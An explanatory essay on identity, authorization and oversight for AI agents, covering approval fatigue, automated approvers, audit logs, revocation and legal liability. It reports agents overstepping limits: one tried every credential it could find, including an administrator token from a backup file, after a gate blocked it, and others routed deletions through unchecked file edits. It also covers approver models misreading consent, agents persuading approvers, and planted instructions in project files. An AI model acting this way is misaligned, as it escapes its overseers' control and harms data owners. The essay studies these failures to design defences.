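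They also argue that existing systems would struggle to issue and revoke tokens for thousands of shopping assistants that each last a few minutes. However, in one of their own examples, a short-lived agent receives a new credential that is valid for 15 minutes and for a single job, so their design would need at least as many credentials. To end all of an agent's sessions, they rely on a "logically centralized" authority and a shared record of live sessions. This is reasonable inside one company. Between companies, somebody would have to run this system for everyone, and DIDs are meant to avoid that kind of dependence.

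The extenders assume that an agent is enough like an ordinary program for the same methods to work. This is mostly true when a company's agent calls the company's own systems. It is less true of five copies of an agent that have read different documents, and it doesn't help with an agent in somebody's browser. A commenter on NIST's post objected that permissions limit what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access. That's correct, but an agent with a DID can misuse the sales totals just as easily, so the objection isn't a reason to prefer a new identity layer.

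The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Both want each agent to have its own identity, tied to somebody responsible for it, and short-lived permissions no broader than the task needs. Kalyanasundaram adopts DIDs and verifiable credentials for agents working outside their own company. Huang and colleagues accept that OAuth works for a single agent acting for a user who has consented. The two sides disagree mainly about groups of agents and dealings between organisations.

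For now, Maya's company is better off extending its existing systems, because they already accept OAuth tokens and most of its agents' work is internal. It should be more willing to try verifiable credentials with outside suppliers, where it has less to replace. Neither option determines whose instructions an agent should follow, or whether ranking the sales staff counts as reviewing customers.

### NIST's project

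NIST took up many of these questions in a February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to show how companies can use existing commercial products to apply identity standards to agents. They asked whether an agent's identity information should be fixed or depend on the task, how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, and how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. They also asked how to tell whether users may see an answer that an agent has put together from several sources, which is close to the problem in the shared chat channel.

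The paper leans towards extending existing standards. It lists MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE and SCIM among those under consideration, but not DIDs or verifiable credentials, though it invites other suggestions. The first phase covers agents inside companies and excludes external agents from untrusted sources. This is a sensible place to start, since a company has more control over its own agents, but the project's first results won't help the data service decide whether to admit Maya's agent.

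NIST's concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST has published a summary of them and now accepts comments on a rolling basis. Responses to a separate NIST request, about the security of agents, are consistent with the concept paper. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found a consensus that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

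NIST's August post, which draws on the comments, warns against five practices:

- giving an agent a person's own credentials
- relying on keys and tokens that last a long time
- granting access that is too broad
- running an agent under a user's local account
- depending too heavily on human approval

Most of these are decades-old security problems, and NIST argues that companies should fix them with existing standards. It also warns that even an agent with tightly limited permissions may find abandoned credentials and use them to gain more access. So if the reporting agent had a perfect identity, someone would still have to find and cancel the key in the old script.

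In October, NIST followed this with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the ten tenets cover both consumers' and companies' agents. One tenet is to keep what an agent is permitted to do separate from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet all ten, and plans demonstrations in both consumer and company settings.

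NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs this project, has renamed it *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, where SI stands for "super intelligence". Biometric Update attributes the wording to a September 2026 executive order that requires federal agencies to use it. The project page still links to the February concept paper under its original title, and it describes the same ordinary workplace software as before.

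## Whether human approval works when requests are many

The head of sales can read one request from Maya's agent carefully, but she couldn't do that if every agent in the company sent her a request every day. South expects that as agents spread, people will face thousands of authorization requests and start approving them by reflex, which is known as approval fatigue. The authorization server would still issue a valid token each time she approved a request, whether or not she had read it.

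### What makes an approval count

An approval counts as a decision if a person gave it, understood what it allowed, could have refused, and had time to look.

In Maya's case, the head of sales taps "Approve" on her own phone, which the agent can't operate, so the approval comes from a person. That wouldn't be true if the server treated an hour without a reply as a yes. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) sets out a similar rule for judging coding agents. An explicit "go ahead" authorizes what the agent has just proposed, but silence, a question, or the agent's own belief that the user wanted the change does not. The go-ahead also doesn't cover anything the agent did before asking. If the agent had read the database at 6:50 and asked at 7:00, her approval wouldn't excuse the earlier reading.

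The approver needs to know that she is giving access to each customer's yearly totals until noon on Tuesday, but she doesn't need to know what a token is. She couldn't learn what she is releasing, or for how long, from the scope "sales.totals.read". She can refuse, because the review can go out without the figures. She would have less of a real choice if the screen offered only "Approve" and "Remind me later", or if she expected an angry call from Maya's manager.

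She also has time in principle, since the agent can work on other parts of the review while it waits. But she may be cooking dinner, and this may be her fortieth notification of the day. As requests multiply, she first runs out of time to read them, and without reading them she can't understand them.

### How much attention people pay

Android phones used to show people a list of an app's permissions before they installed it, and they could accept the whole list or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 users and observed 25 others in a laboratory. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Of the 24 laboratory participants who had installed apps unaided before, 4 looked at the list, 10 knew about it but didn't look, and 10 had never noticed it. Three of those who didn't look said they used to.

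Few people understood the permissions either. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed. Almost as many people thought permission to call phone numbers let an app charge their credit card as knew it let the app make calls. Felt and colleagues suspect that people relied on the large headings, and the heading for this permission was "Services that cost you money". The list still helped a minority, since a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a time when permissions had led them to cancel an installation.

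Android users saw that list once per app, but a coding agent can ask for permission hundreds of times a day. The best published figures are for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which traditionally asked before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Neither post gives the number of users or prompts behind its figure.

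A high approval rate may mean that most requests are sound. If one request in 200 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of them. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands, but notes that the same product's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them. That suggests users review plans more carefully than commands, though they can also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the design.

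Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

People who stop approving each step may still supervise the agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* presents a February 2026 study in which new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them had probably switched from approving every action to watching and stepping in. The Greek Courier's 2026 repost of the study states that these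 figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and that part of the increase may reflect users changing the default settings to suit themselves.

Anthropic tested how often people miss harmful requests, which approval rates can't show because the number of harmful requests is unknown. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

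Anthropic published these results while announcing that it would replace manual approval with its own automated system. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer protecting her own code, who might well do better than 13.6%. The decline during a session is harder to explain this way, since the testers had just as little at stake at the beginning.

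### The arithmetic of a long queue

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the head of sales gets 200 requests a day, one of which is harmful, and she catches 60% of the harmful ones. On average, one harmful request gets past her every 2.5 days. Now suppose that a policy settles 190 routine requests, leaving her 10 that include the harmful one, and that she catches 95% of the harmful ones because she has more time for each request. On average, one harmful request then gets past her every 20 days.

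This assumes that the policy always sends her the harmful request. If it instead treats that request as routine with probability m, the number that get through each day is:

m + (1 − m) × 0.05

| Arrangement | Harmful requests that get through per day | One gets through every |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She reads all 200 and catches 60% | 0.40 | 2.5 days |
| The policy leaves her 10 and she catches 95% | 0.05 | 20 days |
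| As above, but the policy misfiles 10% of harmful requests | 0.145 | 6.9 days |
| As above, but the policy misfiles 37% | 0.40 | 2.5 days |
| The policy misfiles none, but she catches only 17% | 0.83 | 1.2 days |

If the policy misfiles more than about 37% of harmful requests, she would do better to read all 200 herself. The averages also don't show that a tired person misses harmful requests more or less at random, while a mistaken rule lets the same kind through every time until somebody notices. And if the policy sends her 100 harmless requests to be on the safe side, she may go back to approving by reflex.

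The last row uses the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands early in their sessions, before they had seen many prompts. A shorter queue gives the head of sales time to read each request, but she may still approve some without reading them. To measure how often she catches harmful requests, the company could occasionally plant one that has no effect if she approves it.

### Policy written in advance

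A policy can settle routine requests without tiring anyone, but only if something enforces it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents that had a file of written rules, and in some runs also added a gate to block forbidden operations. The gate refused requests in 5 of 90 steps. Agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs with a neutral file and no gate. The agents seldom tried anything forbidden, but the gate stopped them when they did.

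In one case, an agent running a DeepSeek model tried to clear a lock on a calendar, and the access gate blocked it seven times. The agent tried every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file. It then correctly reported that the written rules required a second person's confirmation, which it didn't have. Those rules hadn't stopped it from trying, and an instruction in the reporting agent's prompt to leave the sales database alone might not stop that agent either, so the database itself has to block access.

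Rules also have to anticipate what agents will do. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap in Claude Code's auto mode, where rules settle some actions and a second model judges the rest. The rules let the agent edit files inside its project without a check, because developers can review those edits later. In the tests, the command for deleting stored data or cancelling a job was sometimes missing, so the agent edited the file that listed the data or jobs instead. This had the same effect and needed no approval.

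In these tests, 51 of 142 unsafe actions (36%) went through as file edits. That is very close to the rate at which the policy in the illustration stops being useful. Everyday work would probably produce a lower rate, because Ji and colleagues deliberately wrote ambiguous requests and kept the lists inside the project folder.

A looser policy interrupts people less often but gives agents more access than each task needs. South notes that authorizing a flexible agent in advance conflicts with the principle of least privilege. For example, a rule that covers every customer review anyone might request will allow more access than Maya's review requires.

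### Approving an intention

South and colleagues propose letting people state permissions in ordinary language and then translating them into detailed access rules that others can audit. For the sales database, this might work as follows:

1. The head of sales writes, "The reporting agent may use yearly sales figures for customer reviews, but not contact details."
2. A language model turns her sentence into rules that name the agent, the table of yearly totals, the permitted action and the columns to leave out.
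3. Somebody compares the rules with her sentence and corrects them.
4. Ordinary software enforces the rules whenever the agent makes a request.

This lets her make one considered decision instead of dozens of hurried ones. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, which gives some reason to hope that she would properly read what she is asked to approve. This approach also keeps the language model out of individual decisions, so an agent can't use persuasion to get around a rule once it is in force.

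The main danger is a bad translation. The model might take "yearly sales figures" to include a table that lists every order by year. If the head of sales checks only her own sentence, she won't notice, and the mistake will affect every request from then on. If she checks the rules, she has to understand them, and few of the Android users understood even much simpler labels. The phrase "for customer reviews" may have no translation at all, since the database can't check what a request is for.

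*Aletheia* (2026) offers a way to detect permissions that a task doesn't need. In its example, a developer asks a coding agent to rename a function, but a rule in the project tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside machine as well. A language model splits the upload into permissions to read the archive, run the transfer tool and connect to the destination. Aletheia then runs the task with all three and again with one removed, restoring the files before each run. If the renaming still works without the connection, the task can succeed without that permission.

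The company could test in the same way whether a customer review needs contact details, but it would need a reliable test of whether the review was good enough, which is much harder to write than a test of a renamed function. Removing one permission at a time can also give misleading results. If the agent can get customers' names from either the billing system or the sales database, each source will look unnecessary while the other is available, but removing both would ruin the review.

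### Asking only about risky actions

Risk-based escalation lets low-risk actions proceed and refers the others to a person. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes such a system for running scientific computing jobs. Its agents can read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's project and data folders without asking. They must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, because an agent that changed its own settings could alter what it needs permission for. In the normal approval mode, they must also ask before submitting a job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

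These categories suit scientific computing, where the worst outcomes probably come from changing or running something. They would work badly at Maya's company because the reporting agent only asks to read the sales database, and a system that treated all reading as safe would never consult the head of sales. The company would have to rate the data as well as the action, so that the system could automatically approve requests for a region's yearly totals but refer requests for a customer's individual orders to the head of sales.

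Rating actions one at a time, even accurately, can miss a risky combination, such as the two permitted steps that put customers' spending on the company's website. Someone other than the agent also has to set the ratings, because the agent could avoid the head of sales's review by describing its request as low-risk.

### A second model as approver

A model can review requests in place of a person, and it doesn't get bored after 50 prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, which works this way, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. When the rules don't settle whether an action is allowed, a fast filter instructed to lean towards blocking checks it first. If the filter flags the action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons about it before making the final decision.

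Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process blocked 0.4%. But the second look also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through, from 6.6% to 17% among 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized. With so few cases, the true rate for the full process could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

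In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. If a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the model might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Such an approver could treat Maya's request for a review by Tuesday as permission to use any data that would improve the review.

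Independent results on harder cases are much worse. Ji and colleagues gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling "my stale job" when similar jobs belonged to other people. The approver let through most of the unsafe actions it checked and blocked almost a third of the safe ones.

| Test of auto mode's approver | Dangerous actions let through | Safe actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real sessions at Anthropic | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
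| Commands planted in the study of paid testers | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| Ambiguous tasks by Ji and colleagues, checked actions only | 70.3% of 91 | 31.9% of 69 |

Including file edits that bypassed the approver, 81.0% of unsafe actions in the ambiguous tasks went through. Ji and colleagues stress that their rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Anthropic has also since strengthened the approver. But these cases matter to the head of sales, because the agent that needs totals and the agent that needs individual orders will send her very similar requests.

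False alarms also affect how much work is left for people. With 199 harmless requests a day, an approver that wrongly blocks 0.4% of them leaves people about one extra query, while one that wrongly blocks 31.9% leaves them about 63, which brings back the long queue.

The study of paid testers compares people and the model most directly. The model missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. A person reviewing everything the model approved would therefore add very little if she were as inattentive as the testers. She may do more good by concentrating on a few important decisions, or on those where the law requires human oversight.

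Anthropic's figures from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the sessions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

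### Showing the approver what would happen

Approval is difficult partly because an approver usually sees a request but not its consequences. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for clearing out old build files. It deletes only those files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because each project's settings determine what the command does. The command's text is the same in both projects, so an approver can't tell which will happen by reading it more carefully.

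The Caper system runs each command in an isolated container without network access and records the command's effects. A second model receives a short report of these effects and decides whether they fit the user's task. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result; otherwise, it restores the earlier state and gives the agent a reason.

Wu and colleagues tested whether a report of a command's observed effects helps an approver, using 102 tasks in which a tool secretly destroyed a file and 102 harmless tasks with the same wording. Without the report, the approver blocked a command in 61.8% of the harmless tasks, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. With the report, it blocked a command in 1.0% of the harmless tasks, and 7.8% of the dangerous ones ended in harm. When the model predicted the effects instead of observing them, harm fell to 3.9%, but it still blocked a command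 in 61.8% of the harmless tasks. Under Auto mode, which they ran with an OpenAI model as the approver, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% with no approval at all.

Caper handles only shell commands and can't undo anything that leaves the container. A tool could also detect that it is being tested and misbehave only afterward. Neither of the study's two benchmarks included an attacker who tried this.

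The idea suits the sales database well because reading does no harm until the results reach someone. The database could run the query, hold back the results, and show the head of sales a summary such as "412 customers, two yearly totals each, no contact details". If the summary listed 90,000 individual orders with phone numbers, she would see the problem without interpreting a scope. She would still have to decide whether she trusts the agent with the figures.

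### Agents that argue their case

Anthropic's approver sees the user's messages and the actions the agent wants to take, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic withheld these because it worried that an agent could talk the approver into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. When Anthropic also showed the approver the agent's messages and the results of its earlier actions, the approver did worse on the cases where agents had exceeded their authority.

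When the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, an approver without this material can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. Anthropic also tried hiding the user's messages from the approver. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

People who approve requests usually read the agent's case, and AI systems can be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than experts, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the experts had chosen their topics, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses.

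The study didn't test permission requests. The head of sales knows her own data well and may have to explain her decision later, both of which should make her harder to persuade. But she may decide in seconds, and the agent knows details of the task that she doesn't.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. If the same is true of permission requests, a short form with fixed fields is safer than an open conversation, and Hardt's limit of five rounds of questions in AAuth is a sensible precaution. The form should begin with Maya's own words and a summary of the data, and end with the agent's argument. The argument should be included because the agent may know something relevant, such as that an earlier review contained the same figures.

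An agent can also get a request approved by repeating it. If the head of sales catches a harmful request 60% of the time and judges each attempt independently, an agent that tries three times has a 78% chance of getting at least one approval (1 − 0.6³ = 0.784). Auto mode hands control back to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. The authorization server could similarly show the head of sales any earlier refusals beside the new request, along with what has changed since.

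## Keeping a named person answerable

Anyone who approves a request leaves a name in the log, whether or not they read the request. If something goes wrong, the company needs more than the name. It has to trace the agent's actions back to a person (*attribution*). That person must have had the power to prevent or stop them (*control*), and must have a duty to explain what happened and put it right (*answerability*). People often say "accountability" when they mean only attribution, probably because software can supply most of that by itself.

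A company can have a perfect log and still have nobody who must answer for an approval. This could happen with the database administrator who said yes to help Maya meet her deadline. The log shows that he approved the request at 7:40 on Monday evening and that the reporting agent read the yearly totals for Maya at 7:42. On Wednesday, the head of sales asks who is responsible. Maya says she asked for a review and never heard about any request. The administrator says he had an "Approve" button and nobody had told him that sales figures weren't his to release. The agent's vendor says the agent asked properly and waited for an answer. All of them are telling the truth, and the log confirms it. But the head of sales never had a chance to refuse the request, as she would have done, and no rule makes any of the others answer for her data.

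A company can also make someone responsible for what an agent does without giving them the power to control the agent. Maya's manager might announce that whoever starts a task answers for everything the agent does, which would make Maya answer for an approval she knew nothing about. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled.

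### An owner for every agent

The simplest remedy is a register that lists an owner for each agent. The authorization server can enforce this by refusing tokens to any agent without a listed owner. The owner has to be a current employee, not a team mailbox, because someone must be able to explain what the agent does. She should know the agent's purpose, review its permissions every few months, and be able to suspend it without asking anyone. The reporting agent's owner might be the head of analytics. Other people set the agent's task and control the sales data, so the register should also name an owner for each database.

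Owners change jobs, and their agents can easily keep running after they leave. If the company links the register to its personnel records, an agent whose owner leaves can pass to the owner's manager for two weeks and then stop unless someone becomes its new owner. The reporting agent runs in the evening, so it also needs a deputy owner who will answer the phone then.

Ownership can easily become a formality, especially if one manager owns 300 agents. The company can check for this by asking an owner, without warning, to switch off one of her agents, and timing how long it takes.

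### The audit record

Kasselman and colleagues require audit logs that last, that reveal tampering, and that contain at least seven fields. For the reporting agent's query, the entry might look like this:

| Required field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Authenticated agent identifier | spiffe://company.example/reporting-agent |
| Delegated subject (the user or system the agent acts for) | maya |
| Resource or tool | Sales database, yearly totals per customer |
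| Action requested and decision | Read; allowed |
| Time and correlation identifier | Monday 19:42:07; request 7F31 |
| Posture or risk state that influenced the decision | Agent's software unchanged since the last check; no alerts |
| Remediation or revocation, and its cause | None |

The correlation identifier is a number that every system includes in its log entries about a request, so that an investigator can match them. If the company withdraws the access on Tuesday, it adds a second entry for request 7F31 giving the cause and leaves the first unchanged. Kasselman and colleagues also want services to log a token's identifier or hash instead of the token, because anyone who read the log could reuse a token recorded there.

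A common way to reveal tampering is to store with each entry a hash of that entry and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Changing Monday's entry changes every hash after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the company should regularly send the latest hash to a party that person doesn't control.

None of the seven fields names the agent's owner or the person who approved the access. An investigator with only this entry would find Maya's name and might well start by blaming her. The company should add fields for the owner, the approver, the rule that entitled him to approve, and what his screen showed. In the administrator's case, the rule field would be blank, and software could have detected that before the agent read anything.

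### Stopping an agent that already has a token

A log helps on Wednesday, but the head of sales wants the access to end as soon as she discovers it. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets systems warn each other about security events, and Kasselman and colleagues recommend it for agents. At Maya's company, it could work as follows:

1. The sales database subscribes to warnings from the authorization server.
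2. At 9:10 on Tuesday, the head of sales complains, and the agent's owner withdraws the grant.
3. The authorization server stops issuing tokens under that grant and sends the database a signed message that the agent's session is over.
4. The database checks the signature, discards any stored decision to admit the agent, and refuses its next query, although the token doesn't expire until noon.
5. Both systems log the revocation and its cause.

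The message can also report a higher risk, and the database might then limit the agent to regional totals. Under the draft, services that receive a warning must stop using the old permission without undue delay, but subscribing is optional. A service that hasn't subscribed and checks only the token's signature and expiry time will keep admitting the agent until noon.

Tokens that agents have narrowed offline are harder to revoke. When agents use Token Exchange, the authorization server issues every token in the chain and can keep a list. The holder of a macaroon can make a narrower copy without contacting the server, so the server has no record of how many copies exist or who has them. It can reject every token derived from the original, but this stops the harmless helper agents along with the hijacked one. Biscuits are somewhat better, because each added block has its own revocation identifier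 and a service can reject a single branch. Somebody still has to find out which identifier to reject and send it to every service that accepts the token. A service that checks tokens offline won't receive the identifier until it reconnects.

Where revocation may come late, a limit on the number of uses helps. If a hijacked agent makes r requests a second, revocation takes d seconds, and the token allows N uses, the number of requests that get through is at most:

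min(N, r × d)

At 20 requests a second, an unlimited token allows 6,000 requests during a five-minute delay, while a token limited to 10 uses allows 10. The service has to count uses of the original token and all its narrowed copies together, or fifty helpers with ten uses each will get 500. It should also limit how much each request returns, because a token limited to 10 uses can still export every customer in the database with one query.

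Revoking a token doesn't stop an agent from asking for another, so a company that has finished with an agent needs to remove the agent's identity for good. The owner should suspend the agent first and then look for everything it holds, since deleting its record too early may destroy the only list of accounts it opened with outside services. She then closes those accounts, withdraws its remaining grants and any it passed to helpers, takes down its metadata document, and deletes its keys. The company keeps the logs and never gives the old name to another agent. If a new agent were also called "reporting-agent", it might inherit a forgotten grant, and an investigator reading old logs could blame the wrong program.

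### Tying an agent to a person

The company's register links each agent to an employee. The outside data service can't read the register, so it needs other evidence of who sent the agent.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, start from the position that AI has no legal status and can't bear responsibility, so each agent must be bound to a person or organisation that can. They object that an ordinary key proves neither who is operating an agent nor whether somebody has replaced its code. Their system, BAID, adds three ties:

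- The agent's configuration holds the owner's biometric data, and the agent checks its operator against it.
- The owner proves that she is a real person and records the link between herself and the agent on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that nobody can quietly edit.
- When the agent meets another party, it supplies a cryptographic proof that the registered program is the one running, along with a credential that sets out what the owner permits. The other party can check the proof without seeing the program's private inputs.

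Lin and colleagues built a prototype and report that checking a proof takes milliseconds. The design would suit a personal assistant much better than Maya's reporting agent, because it is meant to ensure that an agent serves only its owner. A whole department uses the reporting agent, and it keeps running after Maya goes home at six. The program's fingerprint serves as its identifier, so each update would presumably need a new registration. A genuine program with a genuine owner can also still follow a hidden instruction in a document, and BAID would then reliably trace the act to somebody who never wanted it. If the stored biometric data leaks, the owner can't replace her face as she could a key.

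SpruceID's *Who Sent This Agent* proposes a looser chain. Authority should lead back to a person, or to a legal entity with identifiable ultimate owners, however many agents and services take part. The agent carries a wallet of separate credentials, for example one that binds it to its principal, one from a bank for payments, and others for what it may do. Each issuer vouches for different facts and can revoke its own credentials. This design fits a company more naturally, since the employer can be the principal and the agent can change its software without changing whom it works for, but it gives weaker evidence about what code is running.

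Both designs could make it too easy to track people. If the agent gave Maya's name to every service it used, those services could piece together what she was working on. SpruceID warns that this would create a "distributed tracking mesh", and that keeping the whole chain on one platform would give one company the same information. The log inside Maya's company is also a fairly complete record of her working day, and her manager might want to read it for reasons unrelated to security.

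The proposed answer is selective disclosure, which verifiable credentials make possible. The data service would learn that the agent works for a real company and may spend $50, but not Maya's name. Lin and colleagues mention signature schemes that would still let the service verify that the issuer signed the hidden fields too.

This works better for some kinds of privacy than others. Two services can still recognise the same customer if the agent presents the same key to both, or if both receive payment from the same account. A service can also refuse anyone who won't reveal everything. If the data service never learns Maya's name, somebody else has to be able to find her when the agent does damage. SpruceID suggests "identity trusts", regulated bodies such as banks that would keep the link between agent and person and disclose it only under legal process. That seems reasonable for an agent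 that moves money, provided the law sets strict conditions for disclosure. An agent reading a public website doesn't need it, and SpruceID also wants to allow anonymous use.

### Whether an agent's deal binds its principal

Suppose the agent clicks "I accept" on a $5,000 subscription to the data service without waiting for the manager who can sign for the company. The service then sends an invoice.

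A human employee who did this would bind the company if it had authorised him, if he had apparent authority, or if it approved the deal afterwards. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents in this legal sense. That doesn't release the company from the contract. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act similarly protects contracts made by electronic agents if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

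So the company can't avoid being bound merely because nobody was watching the agent. It is less certain whether the click is attributable to the company. Legislators wrote these laws around 2000, when such programs mostly did what they were programmed to do, like reordering stock at a set price. A court might decide that a company that sends out an agent to find data has accepted the risk that it will buy some. The company's position is much stronger if the agent presented a signed token with a limit of $50, because the seller then knew that a $5,000 purchase exceeded it. The seller gets no such warning if the limit is only in the agent's private instructions.

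Courts are unlikely to accept the argument that the software is to blame. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave a passenger, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. The case was a small claim about misleading advice, so it is a weak precedent for an agent that buys things.

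Meanwhile, businesses are using their own terms to decide who is responsible for agents' mistakes. According to NDTV Profit's *Black Friday’s AI Paradox*, the retailer Best Buy makes customers responsible for what their agents do, while American Express protects cardholders against some charges caused by agents' errors. Whether a shopper pays for a mistaken purchase could therefore depend on her card and the shop. Such mistakes may be common. NDTV Profit also cites a Visa study of 22 models in which shopping agents failed in about 43% of runs, and more than half of those failures were purchases that didn't match the customer's request.

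### Regulation and government guidance

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with control. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so an approver without authority would not meet this requirement.

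These duties don't apply yet. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate.

A review of business customers probably isn't high-risk. But the Act's list includes systems intended to evaluate workers' performance, so the company could fall under these rules if it had the reporting agent rank sales staff by how much their customers spend. The Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, which is awkward to apply to an agent that does whatever task it is given.

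Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit the tools and data an agent can reach, decide in advance which steps need human approval, and make people "meaningfully accountable" for what agents do. NIST's guidance of August and October overlaps with it on permissions. Such advice would have told Maya's company to decide who may approve access to the sales database, but not whom to choose.

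### When the user agrees and the website refuses

So far, the dispute has been about who inside the company could give permission. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the user gave an agent permission but the website's owner refused it. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that Perplexity's AI products weren't authorized to use the store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognize and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

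On March 9, 2026, a district judge barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's store, finding that users' permission did not override Amazon's refusal. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, an earlier case about a company that kept using Facebook with users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended her order during the appeal and threw it out on August 4.

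The appeals court concluded that it was the user who, with the assistant's help, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains why the assistant's design mattered. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for what to do next. The user's computer, rather than Perplexity's servers, then contacts Amazon. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems had caused messages to go directly through Facebook.

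The court therefore didn't hold that a user's consent outweighs a website's refusal. If Perplexity never entered Amazon's computers, it didn't matter whether it had permission. EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief on Perplexity's side, welcomes the ruling as technically correct, and that seems right for an assistant in the user's own browser. But the reasoning treats the user as the one who entered Amazon's computers, so she may have to answer for the visit even though Perplexity's servers determined each step.

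It would probably help Maya's vendor less. Her agent keeps working after she has left, so it presumably runs on a server. If it logged in to an outside website from there, the vendor's machines would contact the site directly, and the court said such facts might change the outcome.

On September 10, the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The ruling covers only the anti-hacking laws, and Amazon has since turned to contract law. In *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Constantin (2026) describes an amended complaint against Perplexity and a block on Muse, Meta's assistant. Muse's users saw a message that an unauthorized agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon's contract argument therefore also depends on a promise the customer made.

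According to Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, a federal judge in California narrowed the amended complaint on December 1, 2026, but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. No court has yet reached a final judgment on whether a user's permission is enough when the platform refuses. Until one does, a company would be unwise to let its agents use a website that has told them to stay out, even with its employees' permission.

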